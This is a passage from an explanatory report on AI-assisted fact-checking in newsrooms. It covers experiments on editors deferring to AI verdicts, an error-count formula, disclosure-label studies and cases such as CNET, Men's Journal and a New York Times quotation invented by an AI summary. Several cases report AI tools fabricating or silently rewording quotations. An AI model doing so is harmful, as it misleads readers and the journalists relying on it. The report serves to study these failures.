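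Other experiments found no such gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older model, after learning that it was usually but not always right. The model was right on 75% of the questions and the people were right on 71% after talking to it, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

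Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI alone. Human checkers should therefore be more likely to improve on the AI's work when claims depend on interviews, documents or local knowledge. When a web search can settle a claim, an AI may already match an ordinary checker, so it is harder for a person to add anything.

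### More time, more money and more paperwork

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors when they have longer to check or a better reason to try. Each of the 106 freelancers received 48 questions with GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. One group also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

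The freelancers were right on 74% of the questions without the list and 73% with it. Research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Scores were almost the same in a later wave of participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer. The researchers had reworded the questions so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the text, and most news claims are easier to look up than a point of evidence law. Still, the result suggests that an editor can spend twenty minutes on a claim without testing it, because someone who has already seen the AI's answer may search for pages that agree with it.

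The design of the form can also discourage corrections. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people looked at tables from company reports and decided whether an AI had read the greenhouse gas figures correctly. The researchers wrote the AI's suggestions themselves so they could control the errors. They scored each person on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites the experiment as evidence that people tend to defer to machines.

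Half the participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right number. Those with the extra step missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse. For an outlet whose main worry is publishing something false, the missed errors matter more. If its software lets editors accept an AI verdict with one click but requires a written reason to overrule it, they will probably overrule it less often.

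A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. But among the participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors and scored lower overall. The journalist most enthusiastic about a new tool may therefore not be the best person to review its output.

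How often people caught a mistake depended most on the kind of error. They caught 82% of the suggestions that contained a wrong digit and about 77% of those that came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when they had to apply a rule to see the mistake, such as which emissions count towards the company's total. In news copy, a misspelt name is like a wrong digit, while an accurate figure that doesn't measure what the sentence claims is more like the errors that require applying a rule.

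### Are journalists any better?

Professional fact-checkers have more practice than people recruited online, and their reputations depend on being right. No controlled experiment appears to have measured how often they accept a language model's mistakes about written claims, or how many errors they miss when a model doesn't flag them. The available evidence comes from related tasks.

The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes a role-playing exercise in which 24 American journalists decided whether to publish videos during breaking news. They could use software that detects deepfakes, which are videos manipulated to show something that never happened. Most began with ordinary methods, such as calling a source they knew, and were more careful with videos that could have serious consequences. A few relied too much on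 the software, especially when it agreed with their first impression. With so few participants, the exercise can't reliably show how often this happens, but it suggests that professional habits offer some protection.

The other study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), is less reassuring. It followed a newsroom where student and professional journalists used AI to turn articles into short videos. A quality editor counted the problems in the results. The AI had introduced 11 of the 15 major ones, most often by sounding too positive, and 15 of the 19 minor ones. Both the students and the professionals had accepted them. The study covered video-making rather than fact-checking, and it gives no count of the AI mistakes that the journalists corrected.

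Medicine has better evidence on whether expertise helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience helped a great deal, but wrong suggestions still led experts to make many mistakes they would not otherwise have made.

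Fact-checkers might do better than this, because they can look up a source, whereas a radiologist has to interpret an image. But participants in these experiments met mistakes often. In most of the experiments the AI was wrong at least a quarter of the time, and even the chatbots that He and colleagues used mislabelled between 9% and 20% of the headlines. An editor whose tool gets 48 out of 50 sentences right has less reason to stay alert than those participants did.

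### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is to show checkers the evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues and Irons and colleagues found that selected passages made people more accurate or faster without leading them to accept more wrong answers. This is also easy to implement, since many tools already retrieve the passages and would only have to hide the conclusion. It doesn't help if the search missed the decisive document. Checkers judging a long summary should also have the full source.

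The benefit also faded with practice in Jain and colleagues' experiments. When they tested people from the same pool again, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across the full set of sentences. Showing evidence no longer made a reliable difference on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and showing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. Professional fact-checkers are presumably more like these practised participants than like the beginners. An AI's evidence might therefore improve their accuracy little, although it could still save them time. Seeing its verdict might make them less accurate.

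Another approach is to let the AI decide the claims it is confident about and send the rest to people. On the 1,918 sentences in the test, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of several people without AI help was right 80.6% of the time. Sending only the AI's 280 least certain sentences to people raised accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them the AI's evidence raised it to 91.3%.

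These figures are better than either people or the AI managed alone, but most of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person had checked, so an outlet using this method would miss them. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 sentences still had the wrong verdict, and roughly 125 of those were among the 1,638 that the AI had decided by itself.

The method also depends on a trustworthy measure of confidence. Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each sentence and counted how often it reached the same verdict, which takes far more computing than a single check. They didn't ask the model how sure it was, and Sánchez's quiz showed that a model's own rating can be badly inflated. Jain and colleagues also chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used for scoring, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. For a newsroom, confidence is probably more useful for deciding which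 claims a second person should check than for deciding which ones nobody needs to read.

Some evidence supports asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer, but much of it comes from decisions other than fact-checking. *Trusting the Tool* and Jain and colleagues both cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that this reduces overreliance. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, however, participants gave an initial answer and then largely moved to the AI's. The average probability they assigned to the AI's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Because every participant answered first, the experiment can't show whether people would have deferred even more without that step.

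These participants also knew very little about the questions. Their initial answers were right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to defend them. An editor who has read the source first has more reason to defend their own judgment. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) observed 22 people, some of whom chose to examine the data behind an article themselves before using AI. Others started with the AI and confirmed its answers by hand. The study was too small to show which group made fewer mistakes. Check4Facts, the Greek organisation, already takes the more cautious approach of finishing its usual verification before running its tool.

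Under the same principle, an editor checking a draft article would read the whole text and mark any doubts before opening the AI's list of flags. This saves no reading time, but the AI's flags can then only add to the doubts the editor has already marked.

Showing checkers arguments for both sides has the weakest record. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, half the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. They were not significantly more accurate overall than the other group, but they did better when the model's own answer was wrong, which is when a checker needs help most. In the test by Jain and colleagues, two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor harmed people, who may have ignored them because there was so much to read. An editor could reasonably ask for the opposing case on a few risky claims, such as an accusation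 against a named person, but not on fifty sentences in a row.

### How many errors are left?

A simple formula combines the AI's catch rate with what the editor does next:

remaining errors = n·e·[(1 − c)(1 − u) + c(1 − a)]

An article contains n claims, of which a share e are false, so the draft has n·e errors. The AI flags a share c of these errors. The editor acts on a share a of the AI's correct flags and finds a share u of the errors the AI missed. The term (1 − c)(1 − u) is the share of errors that both the AI and the editor miss, and c(1 − a) is the share that the AI flags but the editor leaves in.

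Suppose an article has 50 claims and 4% are false, so the draft contains 2 errors. All numbers here are illustrative, not measured. If the AI catches 80% of errors, it flags an average of 1.6. If the editor acts on 90% of correct flags, that removes 1.44 errors and leaves 0.16. The AI misses the other 0.4. If the editor still reads everything and finds half of those, 0.2 remain. The article is then left with an average of 0.36 errors.

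| Illustrative case | c | a | u | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor alone, who finds half the errors | none | none | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| AI flags, editor still reads everything | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| AI flags, editor reads only flagged claims | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.56 |
| The same, but the editor dismisses half the correct flags | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Weaker AI, editor reads only flagged claims | 0.58 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

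Over 100 such articles, the editor alone would publish 100 errors. With the AI, the editor would publish 36 if they still read everything, and 56 if they read only the flagged claims. The AI is equally good in both cases, so the extra 20 errors come entirely from the editor reading less.

The last row uses the catch rate of GauntletScore, which found 33 of 57 unsupported news summaries. With a tool that weak, an editor who stopped reading the unflagged claims would lose almost all the benefit.

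When the editor reads only the flags, u is 0 and the formula reduces to n·e·(1 − c·a). The tool then reduces errors only if c·a is larger than the share the editor would have found alone. In the example, c·a is 0.72, so the tool helps an editor who would have found half the errors. But a careful checker who finds 80% of errors alone would leave 0.4, while relying on the flags leaves 0.56. A magazine with a strong checking department therefore has more to lose from reading only the flags than a small site where nobody was checking properly.

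False alarms make it harder for editors to keep catching a high share of errors. If the AI wrongly flags 10% of the 48 true claims, that adds 4.8 mistaken flags to the 1.6 correct ones, so only one flag in four points to a real error. An editor who has just dismissed three flags in a row may dismiss the fourth too quickly. As the table shows, an editor who reads only flagged claims and dismisses half the correct flags leaves more errors than an editor working alone.

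The formula also leaves out the new errors an editor introduces by "correcting" a true sentence because of a mistaken flag. If that happened with 5% of the 4.8 mistaken flags, it would add 0.24 errors, raising the total from 0.36 to 0.60. If it happened with more than about 13% of them, the article would contain more errors than if the editor had worked alone. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used wrong verdicts 36% of the time, though an editor who has to open the source before changing anything should do much better.

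The value of u is probably the hardest to estimate. It applies only to errors that the AI missed, and some of those will be hard for a person to catch too, such as a misquotation that several outlets have repeated. An editor who finds half of all errors without AI may therefore find fewer than half of these. To measure u, an outlet could plant errors in copies of old drafts and give some editors the AI's list of flags and others no list. It would then count how many of the unflagged errors each group finds. The planted errors would have to be rare, or the editors would soon learn to look for them.

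## What does "checked by editors" tell a reader?

The number of errors left in an article depends mostly on how much of it the editor reads and what they compare it with. Readers can't see either, but they sometimes see a review label, a statement such as "checked by editors" that people reviewed the material. An outlet can truthfully print that after a day's research or ten minutes' reading, so the label alone is weak evidence that an article is accurate. It is better evidence if the outlet uses it only for articles that were checked thoroughly.

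### What the phrase leaves open

The label doesn't identify who did the checking. At *The New Yorker*, the checker would be a fact-checker who had no part in writing the article. On a small website, the checker may be the person who asked the AI for the draft, or an editor who mostly handles headlines and grammar.

Readers also can't tell which claims the editors checked. An editor who reads an article with 50 claims and looks up the three that seem doubtful has checked it, in the ordinary sense of the word. So has an editor who looks only at the sentences an AI flagged.

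The source that editors checked the claims against probably matters most. Suppose an AI tool summarises a hospital's annual report wrongly and drafts an article from the summary. An editor who compares the article with the summary will miss the error, however careful they are, because the two agree. To find it, they would have to check the report itself.

Most readers probably assume the check happened before publication, but an outlet can publish first and review later. The label "checked by editors" also doesn't name anyone who is responsible for errors.

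Two outlets might each run an article on the governor's claim to have halved unemployment and reached the lowest rate in the country, and both might print "checked by editors" under the headline.

| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | A fact-checker who had no part in the reporting | The editor who asked the AI for the draft |
| Which claims | All 50 | The 3 that looked doubtful |
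| Compared with | The official table for every state, and a recording of the speech | The AI's summary of the governor's press release |
| When | Before publication | An hour after publication, when the label goes up |
| Who answers for errors | A named editor with a published address | "The editorial team" |
| Time spent | Four hours | Ten minutes |

Outlet A and Outlet B both label their articles "checked by editors." Outlet A finds that two states have lower rates, while Outlet B, working from the press release, misses this. Both labels are true, so a reader can't tell from them that the checks differed. EU law has its own test of human review, but the reader sees only the label.

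### Checked against what?

In February 2023, the American magazine *Men's Journal* published an AI-generated article about low testosterone, labeled at the top as "reviewed and fact-checked by our editorial team". The technology site Futurism showed the article to Bradley Anawalt, chief of medicine at the University of Washington Medical Center, who identified 18 errors. For example, the article equated low testosterone in the blood with hypogonadism, a broader medical term, and made links between diet and psychological symptoms that Anawalt said the data don't support.

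The magazine's publisher, Arena Group, replied that the AI had used only old articles from the archive of *Men's Fitness*, which journalists had written under a previous owner. It argued that the criticism was almost entirely about the content of those articles and the editing, which a human journalist had done. If Arena was right, an editor could have found that every sentence matched the archive, but medical advice needs to be checked against medical research or by a doctor. Arena's reply is a strange defence of a label about fact-checking, since it puts blame on the editing, which is the work the label described.

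Arena added that experts disagree about diagnosis and treatment. That disagreement could explain some of the 18 points but not all of them, because the magazine conceded in a note that two statements were inaccurate.

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality, came out in May 2026 after much more editing than most news articles get. Rosenbaum counts five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes in *I wrote The Future of Truth* (2026). Editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations. Even so, 26 quotations later failed scrutiny, after a *New York Times* reporter began asking about them. In one, the technology journalist Kara Swisher compares a language model to a mirror (FlowingData, *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes*, 2026). Swisher told the *Times* that she never said it.

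Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He says the crude errors, such as dead links and false reference numbers, were easy to spot, but some that read smoothly survived. He also says the AI "fixed" some quotations that it could supposedly improve. If so, the order of the editing work matters as much as the amount. An editor could check a quotation against its source in the second round, and a tool that polishes the prose could then reword it in the fourth.

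The 4,000 changes amount to about 14 for each of the book's 288 pages, but they don't show how often anyone opened a source. The book has more than 400 citations. Opening every one, at five minutes each, would have taken about 33 hours, which is not much in 15 months of editing, and it would have been the right way to check for invented quotations. *Wired* ran an excerpt two days after publication and later said that its own fact-checkers had verified every quotation in the excerpt.

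In April 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, had attacked members of parliament who left his party for the governing Liberals. The article quoted him as saying, "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left, they should resign", but he hadn't said it. Cyca (2026) explains in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned a link to a video of a speech and its own summary of his views, which looked like quotations from the speech.

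The *Times* did not put a review label on the article, but its AI policy makes a similar promise. Any use of generative AI "must begin with factual information vetted by our journalists", and editors must review the result. Presumably an editor read this article. The quotation was vivid, fitted the politician and came with a date, so nothing in the text looked suspicious. Even an editor who asked for the source would have received a link to a real speech, and would have had to watch the video to find out that the words weren't in it.

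The correction also changed the meaning. The *Times* now quotes a speech Poilievre gave in April, not March, in which he proposed that voters "should be able to petition to throw them out". Proposing a new power for voters is different from calling on politicians to resign immediately.

The technology site *Ars Technica* made the same mistake in an article that it then withdrew. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, a reporter who was ill and rushing used ChatGPT's paraphrase of a blog post in place of the blogger's own words. The mistake was published even though the article had two bylines and company policy forbids publishing AI-generated material.

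*The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes a trial in which the American news site used AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. An error got through despite the site's guardrails. A single error isn't an error rate, and human writers make mistakes in summaries too. The case is still discouraging, because a 150-word summary is about the easiest thing an editor could be asked to check. The editor has to open only one other article to see whether the summary is faithful.

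### How long does a check take?

The technology site CNET made a more specific promise than most outlets. According to InsideHook's *CNET’s AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes*, it told readers that its AI-assisted personal finance articles were "reviewed, fact-checked and edited by an editor with topical expertise". One of them, a January 2023 article explaining compound interest, gave the first year's earnings on $10,000 at 3% interest as $10,300 instead of $300.

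CNET then audited the 77 articles it had published with its AI tool since November 2022. It corrected 41 of them, according to *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases in the trade publication *Press Gazette* (Tobitt, 2026). CNET (2023) said that a small number needed substantial correction, while several had minor faults such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. It also said that a handful contained sentences closely resembling someone else's, because the editor hadn't used the plagiarism checker properly or the checker had missed them.

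CNET's editors prepared the outlines for these articles, then expanded and edited the AI's drafts. Anyone who stopped to think about the $10,300 figure would have seen the interest error without checking a source. CNET's account doesn't explain how a specialist missed it. The pace may have been part of the reason, since the site sometimes published 12 of these articles in a day (Fogden, 2023, *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles*). People also tend to miss errors in fluent drafts written by someone else or by an AI.

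The pace at Quartz, a business news site, is much faster. Waugh (2026) counted at least 52 articles under one person's name on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*. Waugh estimates that the person produces about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewritten from other sources.

A person who handles 52 articles in an eight-hour day has just over nine minutes for each. Reading all 20,000 words once, at 250 words a minute, takes 80 minutes, which leaves about seven and a half minutes per article for choosing the story, running the AI, writing the headline and checking. If a 385-word article contains 15 claims and the person spends all of that remaining time checking, they have 30 seconds for each claim.

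This arithmetic doesn't prove that the articles contain errors. The person may work longer hours or have help that readers can't see, and a rewrite is quicker to check than original reporting because it has only one source. But 30 seconds isn't enough to find out whether that source is right. Quartz could honestly print "reviewed by an editor" on all 52, but a reader would learn more from counting the day's articles. Under its previous owner, G/O Media, the site published AI-generated articles with serious errors, including one about two NASA astronauts that Harrison Dupré criticised in *Quartz Just Published an AI-Generated Article*.

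Cleveland.com, the website of an Ohio newsroom, has given the job to a particular person. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes how the editor, Chris Quinn, advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" to turn reporters' material into articles with a chatbot and then fact-check them. He filled the post in January 2026. Someone in that position can compare the draft with the reporters' notes and ask the reporter about anything unclear, so a proper check is possible, but it still depends on how many articles the specialist must handle each day.

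Errors in routine articles are easy to miss because nobody expects them. CJR also reports that the *Sacramento Bee*'s AI-assisted evening news roundups have mixed up the days of the week.

### Articles that skipped the check

An outlet can have a good checking process and fail to use it. In May 2025, *Wired* published a story that turned out to be an AI fabrication, by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. According to Tobitt, *Wired* admitted that the story had missed both the fact-check and the senior edit that new contributors' work should generally get. A reader who knew that *Wired* had fact-checkers would have had good reason to trust the story, even though they had not checked it. *Wired*'s checkers did verify the quotations in Rosenbaum's excerpt a year later.

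In the same month, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had used AI to produce it for King Features, a company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. *Sun-Times* editors didn't review the section before it ran, and the paper didn't tell readers that it came from outside. Nobody claimed to have checked the list, but readers reasonably assume that a newspaper's editors have read what it prints.

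*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examines how common undisclosed AI text is, using 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, classed about 9% of the articles as partly or wholly AI-generated.

The researchers then examined 100 of the flagged articles by hand, each from a different newspaper. Only five disclosed any use of AI, all of them about weather, air quality or similar subjects. The researchers found no public AI policy at 91 of the newspapers. Seven others had disclosure rules, which two of them had broken. The last two, the *New York Post* and the *Michigan Daily*, a student newspaper, banned AI but had published articles that Pangram classed as AI-generated. The results were similar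 in a later version of the paper, which covers 200 articles. Seven disclosed AI use, and 186 newspapers had no public policy.

These findings depend on the accuracy of the detector, Pangram. Two of the researchers develop it, and the team warns readers not to treat its results as proof of who wrote any particular article. But a separate test by Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human-written texts. At that rate, about 150 of the 17,059 flagged articles, or less than 1%, would be false alarms.

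The meaning of a flag is less certain. Pangram classed 43% of the flagged articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, but it can't show whether a reporter asked for a full draft or help with grammar. An editor may also have been unaware that a contributor had used AI, as in the *Sun-Times* case. The *Post* and the *Daily* may therefore have enforced their bans badly without anyone there deciding to ignore them.

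Every policy that permitted AI required journalists to verify what it produced. Russell and colleagues couldn't establish whether journalists always did, but the inaccuracies in the articles suggest that many didn't. The researchers found factual errors in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated, about eight times the rate among 100 it had classed as human-written. One of the 41, an *Advocate-Messenger* article about the newspaper's own history, described the paper as printing five days a week, when it prints two. Anyone who worked there could have corrected that from memory. In another, from *Suncoast News*, most of the quotations from a public meeting weren't in the transcript.

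OregonLive, one of the few newspaper sites that disclosed AI use, put a more informative notice on a weather report. According to the notice, AI had drafted the story "based on information from the National Weather Service" and staff had reviewed it. Readers can't tell from this how careful the review was, but if they doubt the forecast, they know where the numbers came from and can look them up in less than a minute.

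### When a label is informative

Whether a label helps a reader depends on how often it appears on accurate articles and how often on inaccurate ones. Suppose that 70% of articles are accurate, meaning they contain no factual errors. Individual claims can still be very reliable at that rate, because an article with 50 claims, each with a 99.3% chance of being right, has about a 70% chance of containing no errors.

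Suppose that 70% of articles are accurate, and that outlets put a review label on 95% of the accurate articles and 90% of the inaccurate ones. Out of 1,000 articles, 665 accurate ones and 270 inaccurate ones would carry the label, so a labelled article would be 71% likely to be accurate, compared with 70% for articles overall. If outlets instead labelled 80% of the accurate articles and 20% of the inaccurate ones, a labelled article would be 90% likely to be accurate. These figures are illustrative.

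| Out of 1,000 articles, 700 of them accurate | Label on 95% of accurate and 90% of inaccurate articles | Label on 80% of accurate and 20% of inaccurate articles |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with label | 665 | 560 |
| Inaccurate, with label | 270 | 60 |
| Chance that a labelled article is accurate | 71% | 90% |
| Chance that an unlabelled article is accurate | 54% | 37% |

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

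odds after seeing the label = odds before × (share of accurate articles with the label ÷ share of inaccurate articles with the label)

Before the reader sees the label, the odds are 700 to 300, or 2.33. The first pair of figures multiplies them by 95/90, about 1.06, and the second by 80/20, or 4. If an outlet puts the label on everything, both shares are 100%, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing about which of its articles to trust. CNET was in this position in January 2023. It made the same promise about all 77 of its AI-assisted articles, and 41 needed correcting.

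An outlet could put the label on only 20% of its inaccurate articles without knowing which ones are inaccurate. It could reserve the label for articles in which someone had compared every claim with its original source. If such checks remove most errors, few inaccurate articles will end up with the label. The label would then be informative because it separates articles that were checked this way from those that weren't.

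Outlets have little reason to use the "checked by editors" label selectively. An article without it would look worse than the articles around it, and adding it takes no effort, so it is easiest to print it on everything. Publishers also care how readers react to labels, which may push them further in that direction.

A "checked by editors" label on every article also doesn't help a reader compare outlets, because both the careful and the careless outlet in the unemployment example can print it truthfully. More specific wording would work better. An outlet could truthfully print "we checked every quotation against a recording or transcript" only if it had done so, and a reader or a rival could catch a lie by asking for one of the recordings.

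The newspaper study suggests that knowing whether AI wrote an article may be more useful to a reader than knowing that editors reviewed it. The researchers found no inaccuracies in about 95% of the articles that Pangram classed as human-written, compared with 59% of those it classed as AI-generated. But the samples are small, so the second figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Almost none of the newspapers disclosed their use of AI. An outlet that does may also check more carefully, which would make its AI-written articles more accurate than these.

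### Accountability instead of accuracy

A publisher could reply that "checked by editors" is a promise that people will answer for the article if it's wrong, not a claim about how likely it is to be right. No AI system can apologise, lose its job or pay damages. The fact-checkers in the interviews by Bozkurt, Cuartielles and others took a similar position when they insisted that a person must be responsible for every verdict. The promise may also improve accuracy indirectly, because editors who expect to answer for mistakes have a reason to look for them.

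An outlet is responsible for what it publishes, with or without a label. The publisher of *Redazione Zero*, the Italian site run by AI agents, accepts responsibility for articles that no person reads before they appear. To add accountability, a label has to give readers more than a reference to "the editorial team", such as which person will answer for the article, how to reach them and what they will do about an error.

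An outlet's response to its errors is a better test of the promise than the label. CNET did fairly well. It paused the tool, audited every article, and corrected errors with notes explaining the changes. It also moved the AI disclosure, which readers could see only by hovering over the byline, and put the editor's name next to CNET Money's. Naming the editor gives a particular person something to lose if the article is wrong.

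*Men's Journal* did worse. After Futurism asked about the testosterone article, the magazine rewrote it almost beyond recognition, but the correction note mentioned only a couple of the changes. The editors removed a claim about the health risks of milk without noting it, and left many of Anawalt's other criticisms unaddressed. Readers who had acted on the first version couldn't learn from the note what else had been wrong with it.

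A day after the article appeared in the *Times*, a reader asked the reporter on the social network Bluesky where the Poilievre quotation came from. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days later. A spokesperson told Cyca that the reporter wasn't a regular user of Bluesky. In the correction, the *Times* said that the reporter should have checked what the AI returned. It didn't mention the editors, although its policy requires them to review any work that involves AI. Readers who saw only the first version probably still believe that Poilievre said the quoted words.

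Rosenbaum took responsibility for the errors, writing, "I should have caught them." He corrected the Swisher quotation in the new edition and confirmed it with her by text message. At Quartz, Waugh found no biography, photograph or email address for the person whose name was on most of the site's articles, so a reader with a complaint would have had trouble reaching the one person likely to know the answer.

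In all four cases where an error led to a correction, someone outside the outlet found it first. Other publications exposed CNET's mistakes, Futurism and a doctor exposed those at *Men's Journal*, a newspaper reporter questioned Rosenbaum's quotations, and a reader noticed Poilievre's. This pattern is partly a selection effect, because errors that editors catch before publication never become public cases. But accountability still depends on how much outside scrutiny an outlet gets. Someone is much more likely to look up the speech when the *Times* publishes a false quotation from a party leader than when a small local paper publishes one from a county commissioner, so the local paper's editor has less reason to worry.

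The size of that chance matters. If outsiders noticed one error in fifty, an editor who let 50 errors through would have to answer for only one on average, and could honestly believe the process was working well. An outlet can raise the chance by linking to its sources so that readers can check them, or by re-examining old articles, either a random sample or, as CNET did with its trial, all of them. This makes the outlet look worse in the short run. CNET's 41 corrections made headlines, while an outlet that never audits its articles will publish few corrections, however many errors the articles contain.

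## How do readers respond when outlets disclose AI use?

In most experiments, people trusted a news story or its publisher slightly less after learning that AI had helped to produce it. This drop, called the trust penalty, is usually small, and its size depends partly on what readers think the AI did. Fewer researchers have tested whether disclosure helps readers tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones, and their results give outlets little reason to expect that it does.

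### How large is the trust penalty?

Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, measured the penalty for disclosing AI use in a study of 1,483 Americans. Each person read an article about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries or the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. A start-up's AI had written all three articles from existing news reports, and each carried the byline of an invented outlet, Intelligent Press. Some people also saw a label saying that the outlet had used AI to generate the article, some saw a list of links to the original reports, and others saw both or neither.

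On a scale from 0 to 10, people who saw no AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness 5.9 on average, and those who saw one rated it 5.5. Scores within each group varied by much more than this 0.4-point difference. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the label would trust the outlet less than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean the label had no effect.

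Readers who saw the label and readers who didn't rated the article about equally accurate and fair, but those who saw it thought less of the publisher, mainly when the article had no list of sources. Toff and Simon think the list reassured people that the information matched what other media were reporting. But a list of links can reassure readers who never open them, and only those who do would discover that the AI had misread a source.

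Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, studied 4,976 people in two experiments. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true and half false. People had written half of the headlines, and ChatGPT had written the rest from the same articles. An AI label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy, or their willingness to share it, by 2.66 percentage points on average, about a sixth of a point on the six-point scale they used. Labelling a false headline "false" lowered them by 9.33 percentage points, more than half a point on that scale.

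Readers were reacting to the AI label rather than the writing. Without labels, they rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the originals. Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered ratings by about as much for headlines written by people as for ChatGPT's. The labels didn't reduce people's trust in the news in general, and ratings of unlabelled headlines stayed about the same.

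Other researchers have found a larger drop in trust. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people, in which an "AI-generated" label reduced trust by 7 to 14 percentage points. Toff and Simon's result is equivalent to a drop of about 4 points out of 100, although the two teams may have measured trust differently.

Toff and Simon found that the AI label lowered scores most among people who already trusted the news and people who knew most about how journalists work. People who didn't trust the news at all gave similar scores with and without the label, perhaps because their scores had little room to fall.

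### What readers think the AI did

Readers who see "AI-generated" seem to assume that AI did everything. In their second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what the label meant. One group learned that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style. Another learned that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources, and AI had written a first draft. The label had no reliable effect in either group. A third group, who learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, reacted much like people who got no explanation of the label. Both rated labelled headlines about a tenth of a point lower than people who saw no labels.

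That penalty is so small that it is hard to show that it disappeared, and among the Americans only the mildest description made a clear difference. Still, the experiment helps explain the result for Intelligent Press. As Altay and Gilardi point out, Toff and Simon's label described a fully autonomous system, so the penalty they found applies to articles that AI produces alone. An article that a journalist wrote and AI helped check might face a smaller penalty.

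Readers are also unlikely to guess that an "AI-generated" label refers to fact-checking. Altay and Gilardi asked people how much they agreed with possible meanings of the phrase, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The average was 5.1 for "AI wrote the whole article" and 3.6 for AI being used to fact-check the content.

The wording of the label can matter too. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider that compared three labels. In October 2025, 415 Americans read a short fashion story, laid out as either a Reuters report or a post on a marketing company's blog, and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. The story averaged 5.03 with the label "AI-influenced", 4.41 with "AI-assisted" and 3.85 with "AI-generated". Ratings of the publisher's credibility didn't vary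 reliably with the label, but Reuters scored higher than the blog (5.21 against 4.61).

Merle and colleagues' labels changed what people thought of the story but not of the publisher, the reverse of Toff and Simon's result. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since readers may use the label to judge an outlet they have never heard of, while one label won't change Reuters's reputation. It can't explain all of it, because the label didn't affect the obscure blog's credibility either.

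The differences between the three words are large compared with the other penalties, but they would probably be smaller on a news site, because the researchers removed 53 people who couldn't remember which label they had seen, and readers who miss a label won't react to it. The study also had no unlabeled version, so it can't show whether "AI-influenced" reduces trust at all. That label may have scored high because "influenced" is vague enough to describe almost anything. An outlet that chose the word for its score could easily mislead readers about how much the AI had done.

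### Does it help to add that a journalist reviewed the article?

Adding a line about human review to an AI disclosure probably recovers some of the lost trust, but not all of it. The best evidence comes from Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*. Trusting News, which trains journalists to earn their audiences' trust, did this research with Benjamin Toff, co-author of the Intelligent Press experiment.

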